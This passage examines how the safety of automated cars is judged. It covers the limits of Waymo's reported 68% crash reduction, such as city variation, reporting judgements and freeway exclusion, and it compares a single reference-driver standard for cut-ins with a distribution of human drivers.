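The overall reduction is unlikely to be due to chance alone, because with 64 crashes its 95% interval is roughly 60% to 76%. But the results varied between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which also gives the crash count, reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The average for the four cities therefore doesn't establish what the rate would be in another city.

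The comparison also depends on judgements about which crashes people would report. Human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported, while companies had to report even minor scrapes throughout the study period. The researchers read the crash descriptions and decided which ones a person would have reported, keeping 22% of 736 crashes across all companies. Waymo's advantage would disappear if they had wrongly excluded about 140 of its crashes, since 50 million miles at the human rate would produce 203. Smaller errors could still change the 68% figure.

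The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points to two further limits. Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22% of the human drivers' police-reported crashes happened there. If the human figures include freeways, the effect depends on how far people drove on them. For example, if freeways made up a third of the miles, their crash rate would be below average, so the human rate on other roads would be about 4.75 and Waymo's advantage there would be 73%. Waymo's cars were also often empty, so fewer people could be hurt, which makes the injury figure look better.

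Even if the 68% figure is correct, Waymo's cars could be much safer than average and still no safer than many careful drivers. In the 100-Car Study, the safe group's rate of at-fault crashes and near-crashes was 89% below the average for all the drivers analysed, though part of that gap was luck.

Conversely, an automated car could pass the crash-rate test but fail the reference-driver test for cut-ins. It could have a low overall crash rate because it avoids the crashes caused by drunk or distracted drivers, even if it reacts more slowly than an attentive person when another car cuts in.

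Crash rates are also of little use for judging human supervision. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 happened while the automation was on and a person was supervising. Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive with a supervisor, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for supervised driving and compare it with the driverless rate.

### One standard driver or a range of drivers

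A single reference driver has practical advantages. A manufacturer can simulate thousands of cut-ins before selling a car, and two laboratories that run the same model should get the same answer. Measuring the car's crash rate before sale would take too long. Wang and colleagues cite a calculation, based on fatal crashes in Germany, that a developer would have to drive 6.62 billion test kilometres to prove a car about twice as safe as human drivers. Comparing the car only with careful drivers would take even longer, because they crash less often.

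The disadvantage of using one standard driver is that it creates a sharp boundary between success and failure, while real drivers' chance of success falls gradually. The next table returns to the cut-in example. For illustration, it assumes that the delay between the other car starting to move over and the driver starting to brake is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 s and a standard deviation of 0.4 s. It also assumes that all drivers brake as hard as the fixed-delay model.

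| Gap when the other car starts to move over | Fixed-delay model | Share of drivers who avoid the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | avoids it | over 99% |
| 25 m | avoids it | 92% |
| 20 m | crashes | 55% |
| 15 m | crashes | 13% |

At 20 m, the automated car can crash and still meet the single standard, even though more than half of these drivers would avoid the crash. With the full distribution, a regulator can see this and decide what share of drivers the car has to match.

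Some researchers want to build such distributions from large amounts of data. Zhang, Wang and Shum (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles*, propose training a model on drone recordings of traffic, from which they have more than 7.5 million trajectories. Developers could then check whether a car's behaviour lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of human driving in the same situation. The proposal has no results yet. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026), the European project BERTHA has developed driver models meant to represent the diversity of human driving.

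A car that drives within the human range is not necessarily safe, though. If most people on a road follow too closely, a car that does the same will look normal. The test also gets stricter as developers add measures. If ten measures were independent, only 35% of human drivers would fall within the middle 90% on all of them. A drone films each car for only a short stretch of road and cannot follow the same person from day to day, so its data combine differences between drivers with variation in each driver's own behavior.

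A regulator who uses a distribution still has to set a threshold, for example by requiring a car to avoid every crash that half of attentive drivers would avoid. That threshold could serve as a single standard for testing. Everyone would know what share of drivers it represents, which the 0.4 s and 0.75 s in Regulation 157 do not show. Researchers could also check it against recorded crashes and near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did.

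The right percentile depends on what the rule is for. A road engineer who assumes drivers react slowly is being cautious, because the road then has to give people more room, but in car approval a slow reference driver makes the test easier. If the driver in the cut-in example took 2.5 s to start braking after the other car began to move over, the standard would excuse the automated car for every such crash that began with a gap of less than about 34 m.
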